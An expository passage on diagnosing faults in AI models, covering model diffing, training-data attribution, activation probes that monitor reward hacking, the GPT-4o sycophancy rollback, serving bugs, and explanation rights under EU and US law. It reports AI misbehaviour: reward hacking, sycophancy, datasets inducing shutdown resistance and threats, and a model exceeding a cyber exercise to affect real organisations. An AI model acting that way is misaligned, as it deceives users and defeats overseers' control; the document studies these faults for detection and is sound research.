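Crosscoder training favours shared components, because a component that helps to rebuild both models' activations reduces the error for both. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) therefore reserve some components for each model and prevent them from contributing to the other. They compared Meta's Llama 3.1 with Alibaba's Qwen3 and found a component in Qwen for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party's positions, and one in Llama for American exceptionalism. Strengthening the Llama component made the model assert American superiority. Changing the Qwen component could switch censorship of topics sensitive in China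 on or off. An ordinary crosscoder missed the American component and found only one version of the Chinese component, which was less exclusive to Qwen.

A reserved component has an $R_i$ of exactly 0 or 1 by design, even if the other model has learned the same concept. In simulated data where the real differences were known, reserving components found more of them but usually also found more false ones. Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore used a separately trained linear map to translate each component into the other model and checked whether it had the same effect there. Reserved components more often failed to transfer than the most one-sided components of an ordinary crosscoder did, which is some evidence that the reserved components represent real differences.

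*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) more broadly questions whether sparse components faithfully describe what a model computes. Changing a component and observing the effect on the model's behaviour partly addresses this doubt. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026), which adapts the crosscoder method to small, specialised changes between model versions, uses such interventions to decide which components to count as findings.

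### Do activations reveal more than outputs?

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) has the strongest result for activations. It covers 33 models that were given extra training, or fine-tuned, on a narrow subject, such as false facts about baking cakes. The researchers ran each model and its original on 10,000 random web texts and averaged the difference between their activations at each of the first five tokens. They converted these averages into related words, and added them to the fine-tuned model's activations to exaggerate whatever it had learned. Although the web texts were unrelated to baking, the results for the cake model were full of culinary words.

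An AI agent had to work out what each model had learned. With the activation results and up to five prompts to the models, it identified the general subject for 91% of them, compared with 39% when it had up to 50 prompts but no activation results. It correctly described what the model had learned in detail for 30% of models with the activation results and 1% without them.

Much of this advantage came from the narrow training. Every training example for the cake model was about cakes, so the model could do well by favouring cakes in every context. When the researchers mixed in an equal amount of unrelated text, the agent's average grade no longer rose above 2 out of 5, the grade for identifying the general subject. The broad training that turns a raw language model into a chat assistant left little or no trace. An ordinary update to a commercial model is probably more like that broad training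 than like training on a single subject.

Using activations is also not the only alternative to chatting with a model. Before choosing each token, a language model gives every possible token a score, called a logit. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, compute the change in each token's logit on ordinary web text,

$$\Delta^v(x) = \ell^v_{\text{new}}(x) - \ell^v_{\text{old}}(x),$$

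and list the tokens $v$ that are most often among those with the largest increases. If "cake" gains 3 points after a sentence about the weather, and the other scores stay about the same, its probability rises roughly twentyfold. A rise from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 5,000 would almost never show up in sampled replies, but the subtraction reveals it at once.

On the same kind of task, Kocher and colleagues' method found more relevant words and led to better descriptions than the activation method. This held for every mixture of fine-tuning and unrelated text they tried, including one with twice as much unrelated text. On models with implanted biases, a single pass found words related to about a third of the biases.

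Activation methods therefore beat conversation on narrowly trained models, but a simpler calculation on the models' outputs beat the activation methods. Neither result shows which method works best for a broad update, or for a disposition that has no characteristic vocabulary. Scores from different studies can't show this either, because the tests differ. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) points out that researchers test methods based on a model's weights by whether they flag individual inputs that trigger hidden behaviour, but test the activation method by grading a description of the whole model. A company that rents a closed model usually doesn't get a full set of logits, so for now it has to compare replies.

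### Which training examples caused a behaviour?

Comparing two versions of a model can show that the new one behaves differently, but correcting the behaviour often requires finding the training examples that caused it. The direct method is to remove suspected examples, retrain the model and see whether the behaviour disappears. For a large model, this is far too expensive to repeat for every suspected example.

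Influence functions estimate the result without retraining. Suppose training has found parameters $\theta$ that minimise the average loss over $n$ examples. To study an example $z$, we ask how $\theta$ would shift if $z$ counted slightly more. The effect on some quantity $f$, such as the probability of a particular reply, is

$$\mathcal{I}_f(z) = -\nabla f(\theta)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z,\theta).$$

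The gradient $\nabla L(z,\theta)$ gives the direction in which $z$ pulls the parameters. The matrix $H$ contains the second derivatives of the average loss, and its inverse accounts for how strongly the rest of the data hold the parameters in place. The gradient $\nabla f(\theta)$ converts the resulting shift in the parameters into a change in $f$. Removing $z$ changes $f$ by about $-\mathcal{I}_f(z)/n$.

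For a model that predicts the average of its examples, we can check the estimate by hand. With the examples 2, 3, 4 and 7, the model predicts 4. Using half the squared error as the loss, $H$ is 1 and the influence of the 7 is 7 − 4 = 3. The formula estimates that removing the 7 will lower the prediction by 3/4, to 3.25. Retraining without it gives 3. The estimate is a straight-line approximation, and for this model its error becomes negligible with thousands of examples.

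Language models need rougher approximations. For a model with a billion parameters, $H$ has a billion billion entries, so researchers replace it with a separate block for each layer and build each block from much smaller matrices. They also add a small constant so that the inverse exists. In 2023, Grosse and colleagues applied these approximations to models with up to 52 billion parameters. Training usually stops before the loss reaches a minimum, and there may be many minima, so the formula describes a small adjustment to the finished model better than it predicts a full retraining. The formula also requires a gradient for every candidate example.

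A high score is thus an estimate of cause, which retraining can confirm or refute. A low score for one example doesn't rule out the group it belongs to, because if 5,000 examples cause the same mistake, removing any one of them changes almost nothing.

Text matching is quicker and easier to understand. OLMoTrace, a tool from the Allen Institute for AI, works with the institute's OLMo models, whose training data are public. It searches trillions of tokens for passages that appear word for word in a model's reply, keeps the longest and most unusual, and shows the documents that contain them, usually within seconds. A match proves that the words were in the training data, but not that the model learned them from that document, since it might have produced the same words without it.

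Matching also misses causes that share no words with their effects. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier experiments in which training on insecure code made models behave badly in general, and training on outdated bird names made a model act as if it were living in the nineteenth century. Searching the training data for the words of a hostile reply would not find the insecure code.

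### Replies in the wrong language

Researchers at Anthropic traced one such fault by working out what kind of training data would have caused it. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian, Arabic or another language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used their natural language autoencoder to describe the model's activations in text. These explanations seemed to focus heavily on the idea that the user was not a native English speaker.

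One of the prompts mentioned vodka, which might have caused the Russian reply. But the explanations referred to Russian before that word appeared, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". They then counted references to languages in the explanations of five conversations, each of which switched to a different language. References to the language of the eventual reply appeared well before the reply began, while references to other foreign languages stayed near zero, so the autoencoder was not just naming languages at random.

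This suggested that someone had translated foreign-language prompts in the fine-tuning data into English but left the answers in the original language. A model trained on such pairs could reduce its training loss by guessing each user's "real" language from faint clues. The researchers searched the data and found such pairs.

Anthropic describes these data as the cause. The evidence is good, because the researchers predicted an unusual kind of error before finding it, and the error explains both the wrong language and the model's apparent guesses about users. A more direct test would be to retrain the model with the answers in English and everything else unchanged. This would also show whether the faulty pairs caused all of the switching or only part.

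A later case shows why it matters to keep everything else unchanged. Ye and colleagues report that, after Claude Opus 4.7 was released, a dataset meant to teach it business skills turned out to have made it more dishonest. Anthropic trained Opus 4.8 without the component that contained this dataset, and Opus 4.8 was more honest. But that component had also trained the model to withstand hostile agents, and Opus 4.8 was somewhat worse at resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material it read. Leaving out the component could explain both changes, but the two releases also differ in many other ways.

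### Predicting a dataset's effects before training

A developer would prefer to catch such data before training, and simple checks can catch some of it. Plotting heart rates in the pneumonia data would have exposed the zeros that staff entered for normal values, and comparing the languages of prompts and answers would have caught the mismatched pairs. But each check finds only the kind of error it was written for, and nothing about the business-skills data looked wrong.

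*TuneAhead* (2026) predicts how well a model will perform after fine-tuning on a dataset, and uses SHAP to identify properties of the data that may limit performance. Side effects are harder to predict, because they can appear in behaviour unrelated to the task. *From Data to Behavior* (2026) reports partial success with data that looked harmless but gave a model a preference for pandas. The method predicted that the preference would rise from 13.4% to 25.8%, and it rose to 30.0%. Searches for suspicious keywords or meanings detected nothing. Results were less regular on a second dataset, which produced a bias towards Ronald Reagan.

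Training data meant to improve a model can also have unwanted effects. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026), which studies when training on some values carries over to others, cites a finding that training on various beneficial values made models more sycophantic.

To test predictions on a larger scale, Ye and colleagues searched automatically for datasets that look ordinary but have surprising effects. They produced 6,575 datasets, most with about 150 examples, covering eight behaviours, including resisting shutdown, threatening the user and acting distressed. One dataset contained everyday questions and answers, but a model trained on it responded to criticism by apologising repeatedly.

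Machine-learning researchers read some of these datasets and chose which of the eight behaviours each would cause. The 21 who passed an attention check were right 63% of the time, and GPT-5.6 Sol was right 86% of the time. Guessing would have been right 50% of the time, because many datasets caused several of the behaviours and any of them counted as correct.

The 86% overstates how well GPT-5.6 Sol understood the data. When the model missed the behaviour that a dataset was designed to cause, it usually answered "resisting shutdown", which 67% of the datasets also caused. Someone who gave that answer every time would have scored higher than the human experts. When only the intended behaviour counts as correct, the model scored 57% and the experts 21%, compared with 12.5% for random guessing.

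Developers could also train a small model on the data first and see what changes. Ye and colleagues found their datasets using a model with 1.7 billion parameters, and 82% had the same effect on one with 14 billion. When tested on five other models, 72% had the same effect on all five. Among the datasets whose effects three AI auditors had all failed to predict, the figure was only 53%. These results also cover only effects that first appeared in the small model. To learn how many side effects a small trial would miss, researchers would have to start from faults in large models and check whether the same data produce them in small ones.

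## What support do people need once a model is in use?

Small trials will miss some side effects of training data, and other faults arise only after release, when the world or the surrounding software changes. Someone then has to notice that the model has gone wrong, find out why, and explain the result to the people it affected. Hong and colleagues found in 2020 that practitioners had little help with any of these tasks.

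### What can change after release

A loan model's error rate depends on who applies, how applicants like them behave, and what the model predicts:

$$\text{error} = \sum_x P(x) \sum_y P(y \mid x)\, L(f(x), y).$$

Here $P(x)$ is the share of applicants of type $x$, $P(y \mid x)$ is the chance that such an applicant has outcome $y$ (repayment or default), $f$ is the model, and $L$ is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one. A change in $P(x)$, $P(y \mid x)$ or $f$ can raise the error. Practitioners call changes in the first two drift.

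Suppose the model is wrong about 5% of established customers and 20% of students. When students make up 10% of applicants, the overall error is 6.5%. If the bank then advertises on campuses and students become half of all applicants, the error rises to 12.5%, although the model treats each person exactly as before. Credit analysts often look for such changes with the population stability index,

$$\text{PSI} = \sum_i (q_i - p_i)\ln\frac{q_i}{p_i},$$

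where $p_i$ is the original share of group $i$ and $q_i$ is its present share. The index is 0.88 in this example, and a common rule of thumb treats anything above 0.25 as a major change. But the index measures only how far the mix has moved. It would also be 0.88 if the model were equally accurate for both groups, in which case the campaign would do no harm to accuracy.

The relation between inputs and outcomes can change while the applications look the same. If rents rise sharply, people with a given income and debt will default more often. The index stays at zero, and the bank finds out only when borrowers miss payments, perhaps a year later. It never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. A model can also cause this kind of change. The pneumonia model would have done so if hospitals had sent asthma patients home on its advice.

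The third possibility is a change in the model, such as a retrained version or a software update that rounds scores differently. The bank can check for this by scoring the same saved applications every day, since any change in their scores must come from the model or the software that runs it. The check is harder for a language model, which can answer the same prompt differently each time, so its operator has to compare how often each kind of answer appears over many replies.

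### Probes as live monitors

An AI agent can do harm partway through a task, before anyone has outcome statistics, so developers also monitor agents while they work. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a monitoring system that starts with probes on the agent's activations, followed by model-based reviewers and automated investigators, and then people.

Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes probes for reward hacking, which means earning the reward for a task without doing what its designers wanted, for instance by copying an answer key. Goodfire, an interpretability company, first looked for a direction in the activations that accompanies cheating. It compared activations on simple, artificial code examples:

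$$d = \bar h_{\text{cheating}} - \bar h_{\text{honest}}, \qquad s_t = d \cdot h_t.$$

The direction $d$ is the difference between the two averages, and $s_t$ measures how strongly the activation at token $t$ points in that direction. The simplest such monitor raises an alarm when $s_t$ passes a threshold. The calculation takes little enough compute to run on every token, while having a second language model read everything is slow and takes a lot of compute.

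Goodfire reports that its probes caught cases that monitors reading the chain of thought missed. To check what the direction the probes use represented, the researchers looked for ordinary web text that activated it strongly. One example was about manufacturers who design computers to do well on speed tests. This suggests that the direction represents a general idea of gaming a measure, so an honest conversation about cheating could also activate it and cause a false alarm.

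False alarms matter most when the behaviour is rare. If a share $\pi$ of conversations is harmful, and the monitor flags a share $r$ of the harmful ones and $f$ of the harmless ones, then the share of alarms that are real is

$$\frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f}.$$

*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives realistic values for $r$ and $f$, although its monitor is not a probe. Anthropic's system prompts Claude to assess the conversation for misuse after each reply. With Claude Fable 5, the system flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labelled potentially harmful, with a false-positive rate of 1%. At those rates, a million conversations would give the following results.

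| Harmful conversations | Real alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 390,000 | 5,000 | 99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 780 | 9,990 | 7% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 8 | 10,000 | 0.08% |

Goodfire found reward hacking in 50% to 96% of runs by three open models on three benchmarks, so its setting is close to the top row. Serious misbehaviour in ordinary use is presumably much rarer. In the middle row, a reviewer who spent five minutes on each alarm would need about 900 hours to check them all, and would dismiss 13 out of every 14.

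A second check reduces the number of alarms to review. If it keeps 90% of the real alarms and 5% of the false ones, the middle row shrinks to about 700 real alarms and 500 false ones. The bottom row would still have about 70 false alarms for each real one. These figures also assume that the two checks make unrelated mistakes. If a discussion of cheating misleads both the probe and the model that reviews its alarms, the second check removes fewer false alarms than estimated here.

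Long transcripts add to the problem because a probe scores every token. With a false-alarm rate of one in 100,000 tokens, a harmless transcript of 100,000 tokens would set off at least one false alarm about 63% of the time if the tokens were independent. The true figure would be lower because neighbouring tokens are not independent, but an operator should still measure false alarms per transcript as well as per token.

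A reviewer also needs to know why an alarm went off. A probe gives only a number, while Claude's self-assessment gives the kind of harm, a priority for human review and a one-sentence explanation. Zhang and colleagues report that the self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had not identified. But the 78% they report measures agreement with another classifier, so harmful conversations that both systems miss don't lower it.

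In December 2026, Lindsey reported that Anthropic was running production monitors based on tools that translate activations into text. The team did not yet consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The *Technical primer* (2026) from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) warns that the effectiveness and limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood. A monitor that reads activations needs retesting whenever the model changes, because a direction that represented cheating in one version may represent it less well in the next.

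### A fault in training and three faults in the servers

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and the new version was noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

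OpenAI's first explanation, which a forum post titled *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) quotes, was that it had given too much weight to short-term feedback. Its longer account adds that the update had introduced a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose the main signal gives a candid reply 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' ratings give them 0.6 and 0.9. If the ratings have weight $w$ and the main signal has weight $1-w$, the flattering reply wins when

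$$0.6 + 0.3w > 0.8 - 0.2w,$$

or when $w$ is above 0.4. Below that, adding the ratings does not change which reply wins, so a developer who had tried only small weights might see no problem.

The tests before release did not measure sycophancy. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that OpenAI had told its testers to focus on tone and style. Some thought the model seemed slightly "off", but users in a trial preferred it, and the company released it. The trial was poor evidence against the testers' impression because it measured much the same thing as the new reward. If users like flattery in the short term, a model that learns to flatter them will do well in such a trial.

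Anthropic faced a different problem from OpenAI, which had to change the model. In August and early September 2025, users complained that Claude's answers had become worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) attributes the decline to three overlapping bugs in the systems that served the models.

The first bug sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. It affected about 0.8% of requests at first, but after a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic, the share reached 16% in the worst hour. A conversation that reached the wrong server tended to stay there, so some users had repeated trouble and others had none.

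The second bug was a misconfiguration that occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never have appeared. Some people who wrote in English got replies containing Thai or Chinese characters. The third bug affected how the next token was chosen. After the model calculates a probability for each possible token, a program narrows the choice to the most likely ones, and this program sometimes dropped the most likely token. If three tokens have probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, dropping the first means the second appears about two thirds of the time.

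Anthropic's tests missed the decline partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, and partly because the results were noisy. If Claude usually gets 80% of a 500-question test right, the standard error is about 1.8 percentage points. A bug affecting 0.8% of requests would lower the score by only 0.64 points, even if it made every affected answer wrong. If the bug affected 16% of requests and Claude got one in ten of the affected questions wrong that it would otherwise have got right, the score would fall by 1.3 points, which is still less than the standard error. The company's privacy rules also limited which conversations its engineers could read, so they had few examples of the failures to work from.

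Studying the model alone could not have explained the third bug, because the error came after the model had produced its activations and probabilities, which could both be normal. The same symptom can also come from training. Anthropic traced the foreign-language replies of early Claude Opus 4.6 to mismatched training data. The quickest way to tell whether a fault lies in the model or the serving software is to run the same saved requests with the old and new models on both the old and new software. A fault that appears with the new model on both versions of the software probably comes from the model, and one that appears with both models on the new software probably comes from the software. If it appears only when both are new, the two are interacting.

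### When the setting and the model are both at fault

Investigators can't always attribute a fault to just the model or just the system around it. According to Forkast, Anthropic first described the cybersecurity incidents it disclosed in July 2026 as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The harness is the software around a model during a test, and in this case it had connected the models to the internet by mistake.

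A month later, Anthropic's diagnosis had changed. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) names a failure of operational security and two alignment issues: motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. By then Anthropic was also considering a separate incident, which AISI had reported on 4 August. A configuration error could not explain this one, because AISI had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access for an exercise in retrieving protected data from a simulated network. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations.

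The behaviour occurred in nine of 43 runs (21%, with a 95% interval of roughly 11% to 35%), so it was not rare under those conditions. But the conditions were unusual, because the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general-release models were off. To diagnose the cause, investigators can compare the nine runs with the other 34 and look for what differed before the behaviour occurred.

Investigators can also ask how the model represented its situation. A model that treated real computers as part of a simulation made a different mistake from one that registered they were real and carried on. A more accurate prompt and a properly isolated network might fix the first mistake, while the second calls for changes in training. Both could produce the same actions, and the model's written reasoning might not show which mistake it made. Lindsey cites both of Anthropic's incident assessments as examples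 of investigations that often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted and which features of the context drove its decisions. Activations can provide evidence on both points, but they can't show that the network was misconfigured, and the text that a tool produces from them can be false. Investigators therefore still need server logs and repeat runs with one condition changed.

AISI has since stopped enabling internet access by default in its cyber tests. This reduces the danger regardless of why the model behaved as it did, and AISI didn't have to wait for a complete diagnosis to make the change.

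### When a result does not show what to fix

Most companies that use language models rent a model, add their own prompts and documents, and can't see its activations. *Results-Actionability Gap* (van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews from February to May 2025 with 19 people who build products that use language models. The products included a tool for clinical notes, voice controls for cars and a legal research system. Seventeen of the 19 people had trouble turning evaluation results into improvements.

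Some user feedback was too vague to act on. One team tested a chatbot with people from different backgrounds, and a young Black woman found it patronising. The team accepted her comment, although the chatbot hadn't seemed patronising to them, but they couldn't tell from it whether to change the chatbot's tone, persona, reply length or question order. A thumbs-down contains even less information. The interviewee who worked on legal research pointed out that an answer can be wrong in several ways, and a single button can't show which.

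Precise scores had the opposite weakness, because many different faults could produce the same number. Several of these products search a collection of documents and then give the model the passages they find. A bad answer may come from the search, the ranking of the passages, the prompt, the model or a combination of these. One data scientist asked, "Which dials do I change?" Six components with three settings each give 729 combinations. Changing one component at a time takes only 12 trials but can miss a fault that arises from two components together.

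A tester can sometimes narrow down the cause of a wrong answer by replacing one component with something known to work. If the model answers correctly when the tester gives it the right passage, the search is probably at fault. If it still answers wrongly, better search won't be enough. This takes staff time and a set of questions with known answers, which many of the interviewees' teams didn't have.

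Other teams had no agreed response to a bad result. One interviewee's company measured "groundedness", meaning how far the source documents supported an answer. The interviewee asked the developers what they would do about a score of 0.5, and whether a bad enough score would lead them to withdraw the product. They didn't answer, and the best plan anyone proposed was to watch for trends. If no possible score would change what the company does, the measurement has no value for deciding what to do, just as Guo and colleagues' framework gives no value to an explanation that can't change an action. Neither a better search method nor access to activations would solve this problem.

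One data scientist's team listed the outcomes it wanted to avoid, turned each into a requirement and tied every test to one of those requirements. A failed test then showed which requirement the product had broken, though not why, and gave the team a reason to act. This worked best before launch. When problems emerged late, the data scientist said, colleagues tended to release the product anyway and promise to deal with them afterwards.

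van der Maden and colleagues argue that informal judgement, which their interviewees called "vibe checks", is a necessary response to unpredictable models, and that researchers should help people do it more systematically. The GPT-4o case gives some support to this, since the testers' unease was a better warning than the favourable trial. It would be wrong to conclude that impressions beat measurements in general, because people remember the hunches that turned out to be right. The interviewees also came through professional networks and social media, so 17 out of 19 isn't an estimate for the industry. It does show that the difficulty of root-cause analysis, which practitioners described in 2020, was still familiar five years later in very different products.

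User testing could also show that there was nothing to fix. In one session, a car's voice assistant did something only loosely related to what the driver had asked for. The engineers called it a bug, but the driver was delighted and said it had done just what they wanted.

### What the law requires

A company that has diagnosed a fault may choose how much to tell its users. OpenAI expected the GPT-4o update to be subtle and did not announce it in advance. Anthropic notified the organisations affected by its four cybersecurity incidents. But when a model helps decide whether someone gets a loan, the law may entitle that person to an explanation even if nothing has gone wrong.

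In the European Union, this right comes mainly from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. Article 22 restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects. Article 15 lets the person concerned ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". For years it was unclear whether this meant a general description of the system or an explanation of the person's own result.

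The EU's Court of Justice addressed this question on 27 February 2025 in a case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit-rating company. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing about 10 euros a month because an automated assessment found that she was not creditworthy enough. The Court ruled that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach that result from her personal data. The explanation had to be concise and intelligible, so a complex formula would not be enough. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her to what extent different data would have changed the result. If the company claimed that the details were trade secrets, it had to show them to a court or data-protection authority, which would weigh the company's interests against hers.

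The ruling comes close to requiring the contrastive explanations that Miller found people want, but a bank may still argue that Article 22 doesn't apply because an employee makes the final decision. The Court had partly ruled out that argument in 2023, when it held in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the lender relies on it heavily. But the applicant has a weaker claim if the employee really weighs other evidence.

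Article 86 of the EU's AI Act would help in such cases by giving people a right to an explanation of the system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements, even if a person made the final choice. The decision must be based on a system that the Act lists as high-risk, which includes most systems for scoring individuals' credit. It must also significantly affect the person in a way that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation using the system must provide the explanation. The right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it.

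Article 72 requires the company that supplies the system to have a plan for monitoring it after sale, and to collect and analyse data on its performance for as long as it is in use. This monitoring would cover all the kinds of change described above, but the supplier of a loan model can't detect a change in how borrowers repay unless the banks share their repayment records.

The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for Articles 72 and 86. In 2026, EU lawmakers agreed to postpone the rules that classify and regulate high-risk systems. For uses such as credit scoring, the new date is 2 December 2027. Articles 72 and 86 are in a different chapter from the postponed rules, so they may formally apply already. But both cover only high-risk systems, and it is doubtful that a refused applicant could rely on Article 86 before the postponed rules take effect. For now, the GDPR is the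 safer basis for a request.

American credit law is narrower, but its duties are in force. A lender must normally notify an applicant of a refusal within 30 days of receiving a complete application, and the duty to give specific reasons applies whether a person or a model made the decision. If the lender used a credit score, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires it to disclose the score and the main factors that lowered it. None of these duties requires the lender to tell applicants what would have changed the outcome.

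### Recourse and its expiry date

Recourse is a set of changes that a person could make to reverse a decision. For an applicant $x$ whom model $f$ scored below the pass mark $t$, a program can look for the easiest one:

$$\min_{x'} \; c(x, x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x') \ge t, \;\; x' \in A(x).$$

The term $c$ measures how hard it is to get from $x$ to $x'$, and $A(x)$ contains only changes that this person could make. An applicant cannot become younger, for example, and one who moves to a cheaper flat to pay off debt loses points for length of residence.

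The applicant in the earlier lending example had 47 points and needed 60. Suppose paying off $500 of debt earns one point, as does each extra year at the same address. The applicant could then reach 60 by paying off $6,500 or by staying at the same address for 13 more years. The applicant needs to help set the cost function, because the form doesn't show whether saving $6,500 is harder for this person than finding a better-paid job.

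Suppose the applicant saves for six months, pays off exactly $6,500 and applies again with 60 points. The bank has since raised the pass mark to 62, so it refuses again, even though the applicant did everything it suggested. Searching for the smallest change makes this likely, because that change usually brings the applicant only just to the pass mark, where even a small update can undo it. Comparing the overall accuracy of the two versions wouldn't reveal the problem, since few applicants may be so close to the pass mark.

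The bank could build in a margin. It could require the advice to work for every model in a set $\Theta$ of plausible future versions:

$$f_\theta(x') \ge t_\theta \quad \text{for all } \theta \in \Theta.$$

To allow for the pass mark rising to 64, the applicant would have to pay off $8,500. Safer advice therefore costs the applicant more, and if the bank allows for too many possible changes, some applicants will get no feasible advice. The bank also has to guess how the model might change.

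Advice can even become outdated because people follow it. A model might give extra points to people with few bank accounts because, in past data, they repaid more reliably. But closing an account doesn't make anyone better able to repay a loan, so once enough applicants have closed accounts on the bank's advice, the number of accounts will predict repayment less well. Because the relation between inputs and outcomes has changed, the bank will probably retrain the model and drop the points. Advice to reduce debt should stay useful for longer, since a borrower with less debt has more money left for repayments.

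A bank could also record which version of the model produced its advice and honour that advice for, say, a year. It would then make some loans that its newer model would reject, but it could estimate the cost from past applications before making the promise. The Dun & Bradstreet ruling does not require this, because it concerns how different data would have changed a past decision. An applicant who reads "with $6,500 less debt, you would have passed" may take it for an offer, so the letter should state whether it is one and, if so, when it expires.
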